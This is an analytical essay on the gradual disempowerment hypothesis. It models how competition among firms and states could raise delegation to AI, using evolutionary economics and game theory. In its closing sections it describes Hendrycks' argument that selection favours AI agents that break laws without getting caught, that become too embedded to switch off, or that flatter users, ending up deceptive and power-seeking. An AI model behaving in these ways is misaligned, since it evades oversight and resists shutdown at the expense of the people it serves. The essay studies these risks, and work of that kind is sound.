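# Competition among firms and states as the driving force of gradual disempowerment

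## The argument and its five premises

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In one version of the argument, the cause is competition, because markets and rivalry between states favour organisations that hand most decisions to AI. On this view, people would keep losing influence even if no AI model ever learned from its own experience.

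CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., to which a technology company offers robots for the factory and AI agents for the office. Suppose that Hammer Co. licenses one AI model and that nobody ever alters it afterwards. In the first year the model answers customers' emails and drafts invoices, which make up about 10% of the firm's weekly decisions (all percentages here are illustrative). Then a rival starts quoting prices within the hour, so in the second year Hammer Co. lets the model quote prices too, and the share reaches 25%. In the third year the model also orders steel and picks carriers (45%), and in the fourth it screens job applicants and draws up the shifts (60%). The model is the same in year four as in year one, but it makes more of the decisions because managers widened its permissions in response to what other hammer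 makers were doing.

### Why institutions have served people

The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. The same six authors published a conference version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They start from the premise that large institutions such as markets and governments currently serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this.

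Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep institutions aligned, meaning that they produce what people want. People control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to function. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence implicit alignment. People an institution needs can strike, resign, emigrate or work slowly, so it has to take some account of them even where nobody can vote. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no modern society has had to manage without it. The literature also calls an AI system aligned when it does what its principal wants, the principal being the person or organisation it works for. An economy full of AI systems aligned in this sense may still fail to produce what people want.

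AI directly weakens the leverage people have because institutions need their labor. A strike has no force at a factory that runs without workers. Explicit controls weaken too, because people who earn less can buy less and so have less influence over what the market makes. Two further claims enlarge the problem. The first is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff have. The second is that institutions influence each other. Firms that have grown rich without workers can spend the money on lobbying or media, which also reduces people's influence over politics and culture. None of this requires deliberate action by an AI system, but Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

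How bad the outcome is depends on whether the loss is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and power shrinks, though their living standards may well rise. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 and people's income grows from 60 to 100, they are two thirds richer, but their share has dropped from 60% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, for example because the economy of 1,000 units pays them only 30 while automated industry bids up the price of land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, describes a version of the relative case in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over civilisation's direction. Whether that is a catastrophe depends partly on which forms of influence one thinks matter.

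Kulveit and colleagues mention competitive pressure on firms and states as one force behind the replacement of people. In the argument examined here, this pressure is the main force, and stating the argument requires more exact terms.

### What changes when the model does not

An organisation is a firm or a state, the unit that competes. Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system, and its level is the share of an organisation's decisions that AI systems make. This measure is crude because it counts sending an email and signing a steel contract as one decision each, so a firm that delegates 60% of its decisions may still make all of the important ones itself, or none of them.

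A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers. A frozen model's weights stay the same while people use it. Nearly all models in service are frozen. *SoftModel* (2026), a proposal for models that keep learning in service, describes the usual practice as updating weights in training and then holding them constant. Operators have good reasons to freeze models. Changing the weights takes training equipment, may make the model lose skills, and requires new evaluation and safety checks, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job*. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which presents a method for updating a released model, treats lost certification as the main drawback. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights invalidates them.

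A deployed model's weights can change through its own use, which is model-level learning, or its developer can retrain it, producing a new version that replaces the old one. Model-level learning is still at the research stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The distinction between model-level learning and retraining is becoming less sharp, and it matters less the more often a model is retrained. For example, Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, whose customers connect an openly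 available model to their work software, collect data on how well it performs, and let the platform retrain it automatically.

A system can also improve while the model inside it stays frozen. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem gave agents a written memory, separate from the model, and ran them through 97 simulated banking conversations, four times each. After every conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote down a rule for next time. With only this feedback, an agent running on the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory. When it was also given the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. Mistral Large and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, each did better when reading rules that the other had written. The feedback in this experiment was always accurate and the tasks repeated, which makes learning easier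 than it would be in most offices. Still, Hammer Co. could replace its model and keep much of what its agents had written down.

Change of this kind is one form of adaptation, which is change inside an organisation, whether by copying rivals, by anticipating them or by trial and error. Selection is a change in a population that happens because some organisations grow or survive better than others. For example, two hammer makers of equal size might delegate 20% and 60% of their decisions, an average of 40%. If the second grows until it holds three quarters of the market, the average weighted by size rises to 50%, although neither firm has changed its practice. The average also rises to 50% if the first firm instead copies its rival halfway and delegates 40%, while both firms stay the same size. Competitive pressure covers both adaptation and selection.

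An optimizer is any process that reliably pushes a system toward some outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. Price competition, for example, pushes prices down toward costs even though every seller would like them higher. The argument's central idea is that competitive pressure is an optimizer in this sense and pushes organisations to delegate more. If so, watching the market or the rivalry between states matters more than watching what goes on inside any particular model.

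### The five premises

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Organisations differ in how much they delegate to AI, and the difference lasts or spreads.
2. Organisations that delegate more do better against their rivals.
3. This holds even if no model learns from its own use.
4. The more organisations delegate, the less influence people have over what those organisations do.
5. Nobody changes the rewards in time.

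The argument depends on Premise 1, though it looks trivial. If each firm's use of AI varied at random from year to year, a good year for the heavy users would not affect how much AI firms used later. The differences between firms have to persist, as habits and investments do, or other firms have to copy the heavy users.

Most of the writing on competition concentrates on premise 2, that delegation brings an advantage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, holds that as AI nears human ability, competitors will have to cede control to keep up. It gives the examples of students who use AI because their classmates do, and programmers who fear that others will undercut them. These examples show that people feel pressure, but not that those who gave way came out ahead, as premise 2 requires. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale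 AI risks, describes an extreme scenario, a "production web" of companies in which almost every firm either automates fully or fails. The advantage could also arrive much earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from autonomous agents. Premise 2 would then apply at modest levels of delegation, to firms that still employ many people.

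Premise 3 is that the rest of the argument would hold even if models were frozen, not that they are frozen. It also differs from the other four premises in that it could be false without defeating the whole argument. If delegation were worthwhile only when models learn on the job, the remaining premises would still lead to a loss of influence wherever models do learn. Only the claim that model-level learning is unnecessary would fail. That claim is weaker than saying learning is irrelevant, since learning could make the process several times faster without being required for it.

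Human influence, in premise 4, means people's practical ability to steer or reverse what an institution does. Formal authority is a poor measure of it. Hammer Co.'s owner can overrule the model at any time, but doing so is expensive if she no longer employs anyone who knows how to buy steel. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, describes how people could lose this influence. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon identified three mechanisms. Automation may remove people from a decision entirely, or AI systems may in effect become members of the group that decides. The third, which he finds the most subtle, is agenda control, in which people still choose but an AI system has drawn up the options. At Hammer Co., a manager would pick one of three steel suppliers without hearing about the other forty. Each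 step can be sensible, even if thousands of them together leave no human deciding anything.

This account explains how delegation could cost people their influence, but it does not show that delegation must do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how delegation could lead to dependence and then disempowerment, but adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Similarly, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide, and a firm could delegate more while keeping both figures healthy. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about how organisations will delegate in practice when they are in a hurry.

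Premise 5 concerns taxes, liability rules, licensing, treaties and anything else that could make heavy delegation less profitable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his reading, they show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually interpret new technology, quarrel over it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. The objection is strong against any forecast that treats premise 5 as certain, but weaker against the argument as a conditional. Kulveit and colleagues also call for governance to address the erosion of human influence, which suggests they think people can act. Jedlička's case shows that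 conflict is likely, but conflict can leave the rewards for delegation unchanged.

If all five premises hold, the average level of delegation rises, human influence falls as it rises, and nobody halts the fall. The premises do not by themselves show how far influence falls or whether the loss is permanent. If delegation stops being advantageous at 70% of decisions, the process stops there, and people may retain a good deal of control over the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. They would most likely lack those means because of a link between premises 4 and 5. Laws and treaties are made by institutions, so people who have lost influence over governments are less able to change what competition rewards. Delay therefore makes correction harder, and "in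 time" in premise 5 means before people have lost too much of that influence.

### How this differs from a takeover by one system

In the better-known scenario, a single AI system improves itself until nobody can match it and then takes control. The danger comes from the system's aims, and the takeover is an event that somebody might detect or prevent. Making the system do what its principal wants would remove the threat. The same remedy does little in the competitive version, because Hammer Co.'s model already does exactly what its managers ask. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the general point that people could end up disempowered, or even extinct, even if developers succeeded in keeping AI systems from seeking power.

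Self-improvement also plays a different part. It lifts the single system above everyone else, whereas competing firms can delegate more even if their model does not improve. The two scenarios are compatible, since an AI system that sought power could gain it more easily in an economy where firms and ministries had already handed over most of their decisions. In the philosopher Kasirzadeh's gradual account, as Jedlička summarises it, many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until a sequence of shocks brings an irreversible collapse.

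## How selection changes a population of organisations

Selection can raise a market's average level of delegation without any firm changing how much it delegates, as the example of the two hammer makers showed. Biologists developed the mathematics of this process, which applies to firms with few changes and gives the direction and speed of the change.

### Lewontin's conditions, applied to firms

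In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which natural selection changes a population. Individuals differ in some trait (variation), offspring resemble their parents in that trait, whether or not genes cause the resemblance (inheritance), and individuals with some versions of the trait tend to have more offspring than others (difference in success).

For firms, variation means that one hammer maker lets AI systems make 80% of its decisions while another lets them make 20%. Inheritance means that a firm's level of delegation next year resembles its level this year, because software, permissions and habits carry over and new branches usually work like the old ones. Difference in success means that firms that delegate more tend to grow faster. Gains in market share take the place of births, and closures take the place of deaths.

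The process fails if any of the conditions fails. If firms were identical, there would be nothing to select among. If their differences vanished within a year, as in the random case described under premise 1, those differences would have no lasting effect. If all firms grew equally fast, their market shares would never change. Premise 1 covers variation and inheritance, but it also allows differences to spread by copying. Premise 2 covers difference in success.

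Inheritance is the part of evolutionary theory that fits firms least well. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares a firm's routines to genes, but adds that routines operate inside rules that people design and that organisations also learn from one another. Scholars dispute whether firms evolve in any strict sense, but selection can still change a population of firms as long as the differences between them last.

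### The replicator equation

Suppose the hammer market contains two kinds of firm. High delegators let AI systems make 80% of their decisions, hold 10% of the market and grow 7% a year. Low delegators let AI systems make 20% of their decisions, hold the other 90% and grow 2% a year. The figures are illustrative. Weighted by sales, firms delegate an average of 26% of their decisions.

The replicator equation describes how the shares move:

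dx/dt = x (f − F)

Here x is the market share of one kind of firm, dx/dt is the rate at which that share changes, f is the growth rate of that kind of firm, and F is the average growth rate of the market, with each kind weighted by its share. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), a theoretical paper on when people check the output of AI, states the same rule in words, that a strategy grows if its payoff exceeds the population average.

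In the hammer market F is 2.5%, so high delegators grow 4.5 points faster than average. Multiplying by their 10% share gives a gain of about 0.45 percentage points of the market in the first year. (With growth counted once a year, the gain is 0.44 points.)

With only two kinds of firm, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = x(1 − x) times the difference between their growth rates, where x is the high delegators' market share. The product x(1 − x) is 0.09 when that share is a tenth and 0.25 when it is half. The share therefore rises in an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

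High delegators take about 46 years to reach half the market. At the start they sell one hammer for every nine that low delegators sell. Their sales grow 7% a year and low delegators' sales grow 2%, so the ratio grows each year by a factor of 1.07/1.02, or about 1.049. It has to grow ninefold to reach one to one, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.049 years. If high delegators grew 52% a year instead, the factor would be 1.49 and they would reach half the market in about 5.5 years.

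A firm growing 52% a year becomes roughly ten times larger over those 5.5 years, which few established manufacturers achieve. But the speed of the takeover depends only on the ratio between the two groups' annual growth factors, so high delegators would take over equally fast if they grew 20% a year while low delegators shrank by about a fifth each year. Selection can therefore be quick where many firms are failing, even in a market that is not expanding.

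### The Price equation

The replicator equation holds each firm's practice constant. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that also covers change inside the units, here firms:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

A firm's level of delegation is z, and Δz is its change over the year. Z is the market average of z, weighted by sales, and ΔZ is the change in that average. A firm's growth factor, w, is its sales at the end of the year divided by its sales at the start, so it is 1.07 for high delegators and 1.02 for low ones. W is the average growth factor, here 1.025. Cov is covariance, which is positive when firms that delegate more than average also grow more than average. E is an average weighted by sales at the start of the year.

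The covariance part measures selection. The other part measures change inside firms and gives more weight to firms that grew.

In the first year, high delegators are 54 percentage points above average in delegation and 0.045 above average in growth factor. Low delegators are 6 points below average in delegation and 0.005 below average in growth factor. The average product of these differences, weighted by market share, is 0.1 × 54 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 6 × 0.005 = 0.27. Dividing this by the average growth factor, 1.025, gives 0.26, so selection raises average delegation by about 0.26 percentage points, from 26% to 26.26%.

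If every firm also raises its own level of delegation by 3 points during the year, average delegation rises by 3.26 points. Change inside firms contributes 3 of those points, and selection contributes the other 0.26, or about 8% of the increase.

Three points a year is slow compared with Hammer Co., which went from 10% to 60% in three years. If every firm changed as fast as Hammer Co. did, selection would account for less than 2% of the change.

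| Yearly growth of high delegators (low delegators grow 2%) | Years to half the market | First-year rise from selection | Selection's share if every firm also adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46 | 0.26 points | 8% |
| 12% | 23 | 0.52 points | 15% |
| 22% | 12 | 1.04 points | 26% |
| 52% | 5.5 | 2.52 points | 46% |

Even with a growth gap of 50 points, selection produces slightly less than half of the first year's change.

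Weak inheritance reduces the effect of selection. If each firm's level of delegation drifts halfway back toward the average during the year, high delegators fall from 80% to 53% and low delegators rise from 20% to 23%. The equation's term for change inside firms is then −0.13, which cancels half of the gain from selection.

### Selection and competitive pressure are different claims

Unless the gaps in growth are very large, most fast change in delegation has to come from adaptation. The claim that selection will fill the economy with heavy delegators within ten years needs evidence of growth gaps as large as those in the table's lower rows, or of widespread failure among light delegators. The claim that competitive pressure will do this is easier to defend, because it also covers managers who copy a rival or act before a rival overtakes them. Measurements of real industries can show how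 much selection and adaptation each contribute.

Firms can adapt to rivals even when they are all alike. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the firms are identical and none grows at another's expense, so selection plays no part. When one firm replaces workers with AI, total demand falls because the workers have less to spend, but in a market of N firms, the firm that automated bears only 1/N of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose jointly, and the excess grows with the number of competitors. In one illustrative case, where AI costs 30% of the wage, firms in a highly competitive market automate at twice the jointly chosen rate.

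The remaining 92% of the change in the hammer market happened inside firms, and that part of the Price equation includes every reason a firm might have for delegating more, not just competitive pressure. A monopolist would also hand over invoicing to a model if that were cheaper. Evidence that firms are delegating more therefore doesn't by itself show that competition is the cause.

The selection part has a similar limit. As Harré points out, the equation uses only covariances and makes no assumptions about causes. If the high delegators happened to sell in faster-growing countries, selection would still add 0.26 points, even if delegation had not increased their sales. Premise 2 would then lack support even though high delegators were outgrowing other firms.

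The split between selection and internal change also depends on which unit is counted. Harré uses a version of the equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them, and applies it to teams, divisions and firms. If Hammer Co. moved money from a sales office staffed by people to one staffed by AI agents, an analyst counting firms would record change inside a firm, while an analyst counting offices would record selection.

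### Why imitation is faster

Firms can copy a successful practice much faster than they can outgrow those who lack it. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use a standard rule for copying in their simulation of how people adopt AI. One person looks at another chosen at random and takes over that person's way of using AI with probability

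1 / (1 + e^(−δ(b − a)))

where a is the observer's own skill, b is the other person's skill, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and δ sets how strongly a difference in skill affects the choice. If the two are equally skilled, the probability is one half. The larger the other's lead, the closer it comes to one.

The same rule applies to hammer makers if a and b stand for profits. Suppose the firms are equal in size, each compares itself with one rival a year, and δ(b − a) is 1.1 when a low delegator compares itself with a high delegator. A low delegator then copies a high one with probability 75%, and a high delegator copies a low one with probability 25%. Because of this 50-point difference, the share of high delegators grows at a rate of 0.5 × x(1 − x) a year.

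This equation has the same form as the replicator equation for two kinds of firm, and it gives the same S-shaped curve. Few firms copy at first because there are few high delegators to copy, and few copy at the end because few low delegators remain. But copying is much faster than selection. High delegators go from a tenth of the market to half in four to five years, which selection alone would match only if they grew about 68% a year. In the first year, copying raises average delegation by 2.7 points, about ten times as much as selection does.

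The equations for the two processes look alike, so a model built on them does not show which one is at work. The game theory appendix of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) gives both a cultural reading of such dynamics, in which actors change their strategies, and a biological one, in which the proportions shift as strategies multiply or die out. Much of this literature calls both processes selection, but here the word means only the biological one.

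Managers can copy only what they can see of their rivals, and they choose what to copy by what they believe explains a rival's success, so imitation can spread a practice that does not raise profits. A firm may buy the same software as its rival but lack the staff who made it work there. Imitation also removes the variation that selection needs, so once every hammer maker has copied the firms that delegate heavily, selection on this trait stops.

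### What models of delegation assume and find

Several researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study whether delegation to AI spreads. In these models each strategy earns a payoff, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The results vary a good deal, mostly because the payoffs differ between models.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes a model from *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024). Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund does not reach 120 units, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they have left. Players can act for themselves or hand the whole game to a simple program, and they tend to copy more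 successful players.

Delegating differs from playing in person only in when mistakes can happen. People who play for themselves can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only beforehand, when they choose or program their agent. Most players delegate until the probability of a mistake reaches about 9% for those who program their own agent and about 38% for those who pick a ready-made one. If no one makes mistakes, delegation has no advantage.

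Delegation spreads in this model even though the programs never learn, which fits premise 3, that delegation would be advantageous even with frozen models. This support is modest because the game is simple and delegation in it saves neither time nor wages, which would be a firm's most likely reasons to delegate. People also may not behave as the model predicts. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, participants said they would rather program their own agent than choose a ready-made one.

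In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, heavy use of AI outcompetes light use but leaves everyone worse off in the long run. People learn a skill by copying the most skilled person. On average they fall short of that person, and their results vary. AI reduces both the shortfall and the variation. In the main comparison, light users, who ask AI for advice but do the work themselves, cut the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%. Heavy users, who let AI produce most of the work, cut both by half. A population that adopts heavy use improves faster at first, but after 18 generations one that adopts light use overtakes it, because wider variation occasionally produces someone exceptional for the others to copy.

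When the two kinds of user mix freely, heavy use still takes over, because its users do better in each generation. Light use wins only where people learn almost entirely within their own group. In one run, 85% of learning within the group was enough, while in a wider comparison the threshold was about 90%. Zhong and colleagues describe these results as individual and group selection, but in their simulations strategies spread by copying and no group grows or dies out, so in this report's terms the process is adaptation.

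Whether heavy or light use wins depends on the payoffs. In the probability distribution that Zhong and colleagues chose, a learner's average skill is the best person's skill minus α plus about 0.58β. With the values above, heavy use gives a higher average than light use only if α is more than about 0.87 times β. In a task where learners come close to the best person on average but vary widely, light use would win without any group boundaries. Zhong and colleagues report that changing the learning parameters altered the speed of the process but not the winner, which suggests that the values they tried favoured heavy use. They acknowledge the model lacks strong empirical validation.

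Hila treats the choice between delegating and checking as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The assumed payoff is highest for a person who delegates while others check, followed by one who checks among checkers, one who delegates among delegators, and one who checks while others delegate. If these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a share x of the population delegates, delegators earn 2 − x more than checkers. This difference is always positive, so delegation spreads until nobody checks, and each person earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone checked.

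The outcome changes if the payoff from delegating among people who check is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers audit the work. The advantage of delegating is then 2x − 1, where x is the share of delegators. Delegators lose ground whenever they are fewer than half the population, so a 10% minority would shrink and a 60% majority would take over. Theorists call this frequency-dependent selection, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as the case where a behaviour's success depends on how common it is. Selection in the worked example's hammer market is not frequency-dependent, because the growth gap stays at five points whatever the shares. Hila likewise expects more than one possible outcome: a lock-in where nearly everyone delegates, a mixed population with a lasting minority of checkers, or widespread checking under rules set by institutions. Hila offers no data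 on which is likely.

Other papers settle the answer in their starting assumptions. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that deserves little weight as evidence, concludes that workers will keep a significant share of tasks. It assumes that machines never get worse and that tasks, once handed over, are never handed back. People can then keep a share only if they stay better at some tasks however much machines improve, and the model assumes they do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users of AI assistants who tend to copy better-scoring users. It assumes from the start that people supervise the assistants very little, on the grounds that checking each decision would be impractical or expensive. The simulation can therefore compare kinds of assistant, but it cannot show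 whether delegation would have spread.

The delegation research that Han and colleagues review includes no model of firms competing for customers. Most of it is experiments on how people behave after delegating. In some, people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, while in others delegation made dishonesty more likely. Neither finding shows whether delegators grow faster. Han and colleagues also note that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although a company may own many of them and coordinate what they do. They suggest multilevel models in which both the agents and the organisations behind them interact. A model of the hammer market would need that structure, with payoffs based on the growth of real firms.

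## Whether competing organisations evolve

The replicator and Price equations describe what selection does once firms differ in lasting ways and grow at different rates. Economists have argued since 1950 about how well this describes real markets. They began by asking how their theory could assume that firms maximise profit when most managers plainly lack the knowledge to do so.

### Markets that weed out firms

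Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that under uncertainty, the goal of maximising profit doesn't tell a manager what to do. Suppose Hammer Co. is choosing between two steel contracts, each with many possible outcomes. If one has both the higher average profit and the greater chance of a ruinous loss, the goal of maximising profit doesn't settle which is better. Alchian therefore looked at firms' results instead of their managers' reasoning. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do.

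In Armen Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers drive out of Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving, though no driver planned anything. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the cars still moving will be on that road instead, without any driver changing route.

Alchian's example about wages is closer to delegation to AI. In it, wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. But firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Delegation to AI could rise in the same way, even if every manager truthfully denied having reacted to competition.

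Alchian made weaker claims for this process than many of his later readers have. A firm survives by doing better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Hammer Co. could carry on for decades with 20% of its decisions delegated if no rival did better. Selection can also favour only practices that some firm has tried. If every hammer maker keeps people in charge of buying steel, nobody finds out whether an AI buyer would have been more profitable.

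Firms may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed a thought experiment from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has prospered for a decade with AI setting its prices may have been lucky in the same way. To tell, one would need to know how many firms had started out as it did.

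Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that firms that behave very differently from profit maximisers lose money and shrink, so economists may treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion. Many economists now read Alchian in the same way. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, for instance, credits him with the view that the managers of surviving firms came close to maximising profit. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a historical study by Clément Levallois, both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim Alchian as a forerunner. But Alchian himself doubted that surviving firms' actions would converge on the best possible ones.

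The two versions have different consequences for the disempowerment argument. If Friedman is right and heavy delegation is the most profitable policy, the economy should end up close to heavy delegation. On Alchian's view, firms that delegate more become more common only if they happen to beat their actual competitors, and delegation can stop increasing well below the most profitable level.

### What a firm passes on

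Sidney Winter, who later became a founder of modern evolutionary economics, examined Friedman's argument in the 1960s and found that it needed conditions nobody had established. A market rewards what a firm did, but what the firm does next depends on the habits and rules behind the action. Suppose Hammer Co. had a good year because one manager guessed correctly about steel prices. The firm may expand as a result, even though the manager may guess wrongly next time. A firm also gains nothing from a good rule it never has to use, such as an excellent plan for a steel shortage in years when steel is plentiful.

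Selection also requires profitable firms to use their profits to grow, and many don't. If the owners of the heavy delegators in the hammer market took most of the extra profit as dividends, and the gap in growth shrank from five percentage points to one, those firms would need about 225 years instead of 46 to reach half the market.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms run on persistent routines, the regular ways in which they set prices, hire people, place orders and decide what to invest in. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that employees can use it without being able to write it down. A profitable firm extends its routines as it grows, so they become more common in the industry.

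Nelson and Winter thought firms could change their routines. In their models, a firm that earns enough carries on as before, while one that earns too little searches for something better by altering its own routines or copying another firm's. They accepted that this made their theory Lamarckian, after the naturalist who believed that organisms pass on traits acquired during life. How much Hammer Co. delegates to its AI is a routine in their sense. If they are right, a hammer maker is most likely to expand its AI's permissions after a bad year, and profitable firms will be slower to change.

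Alchian had also treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and thought that people who copied badly would sometimes stumble on something better than the original. Both theories therefore mix selection with adaptation, and in both, selection has little effect unless behaviour persists.

### Poor copies and few generations

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, also attacked the comparison with biology over persistence in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He responded to the claim that limited resources and competing actors are enough to produce evolution by asking how much selection there would be. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million units in each generation, and in his example a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through the population. Companies seldom have offspring, and those offspring resemble them only loosely,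 because much of a company's character comes from its chief executive and other senior people, who cannot be duplicated. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection from more than four generations back has no remaining effect.

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, leaving survivors that are more competent than average. He calls this a single winnowing. Stars that explode early are also missing from the night sky, but new stars don't inherit the long lives of old ones, so stars don't develop machinery for burning longer. The complicated features of companies come from the people who design them. Bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information by sorting good designs from bad.

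The disempowerment argument can hold even if nearly all of this is true, because people have already designed the complicated part, the AI model, and selection only has to shift how much firms use it. If firms are sorted into eight bands by their level of delegation, picking out one band takes roughly three bits of selection. A shake-out in which seven firms in eight failed could supply those bits if all the survivors came from the same band. Designing a purchasing system that involves a thousand yes-or-no choices would take about a thousand bits, far more than any industry's bankruptcies could provide. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar objection in a comment, using the example of a self-copying nanobot that loses its off switch. That change adds no complexity and needs only one step of selection, yet its effects could be enormous.

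However, even selection along one dimension needs lasting differences between firms. When firms in the hammer market drifted halfway back to the average, the first year's gain shrank to 0.13 points, and the gap between heavy and light delegators halved. If the heavy delegators' growth advantage shrinks with the gap, the second year adds about 0.03 points and the third less than 0.01. Selection then raises average delegation by less than 0.2 points in total, however long it continues, unless something creates new differences between firms.

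Delegation to AI agents may make firms easier to copy. A firm that opens a second factory cannot duplicate the manager who knows how to buy steel, but it can give the factory exact copies of its frozen model, written instructions and permissions. As agents take over more of a firm's routine, less of that routine depends on tacit knowledge. Yudkowsky's objection about copying therefore weakens somewhat as firms delegate more, though his objection about the small number of generations does not. Exact copying also leaves selection less variation to work on, as he points out for nanodevices. Hammer makers that license the same model would differ mainly in how much they let it decide.

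### Selection among AI systems

Some writers think the AI systems themselves could evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will differ because users want them for different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions and reuse their data and designs. Companies will also copy some agents more often than others. Generations could be very short, sometimes only minutes, so Yudkowsky's objection that there are too few generations would not apply.

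Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adds that evolution usually produces selfish behaviour. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to. For example, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. Likewise, an agent so embedded in a firm's daily work that nobody dares switch it off will outlast one that is easy to remove. After many rounds of this competition, he expects the most influential agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

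To put numbers on his example of the two agents, suppose breaking a rule brings in 100 units of profit and the chance of being caught is 5%. If the fine is 1,000, the expected cost is 50, so the unscrupulous agent is 50 units ahead on average and firms have a reason to buy it. If the fine is 3,000, the expected cost is 150 and the scrupulous agent is 50 units ahead. Which agent spreads therefore depends on the fine and the chance of detection, both of which people can change.

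The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 response on Marginal Revolution, that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments. He wanted a properly worked-out model in which people, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they had when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. In the model, people could also offer AI systems contracts that reward good results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

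Contracts would help only if an AI system valued the reward, which Cowen doesn't establish. His point about pleasing people is stronger, but it partly supports Hendrycks, who expects some systems to spread because they merely appear useful, for instance by telling users what they already believe. Flattery of this kind pleases users, so these systems will have successors too.

### Dogs, airlines and ferals

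In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make Cowen's point in biological terms. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made most of them meek and friendly by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing.

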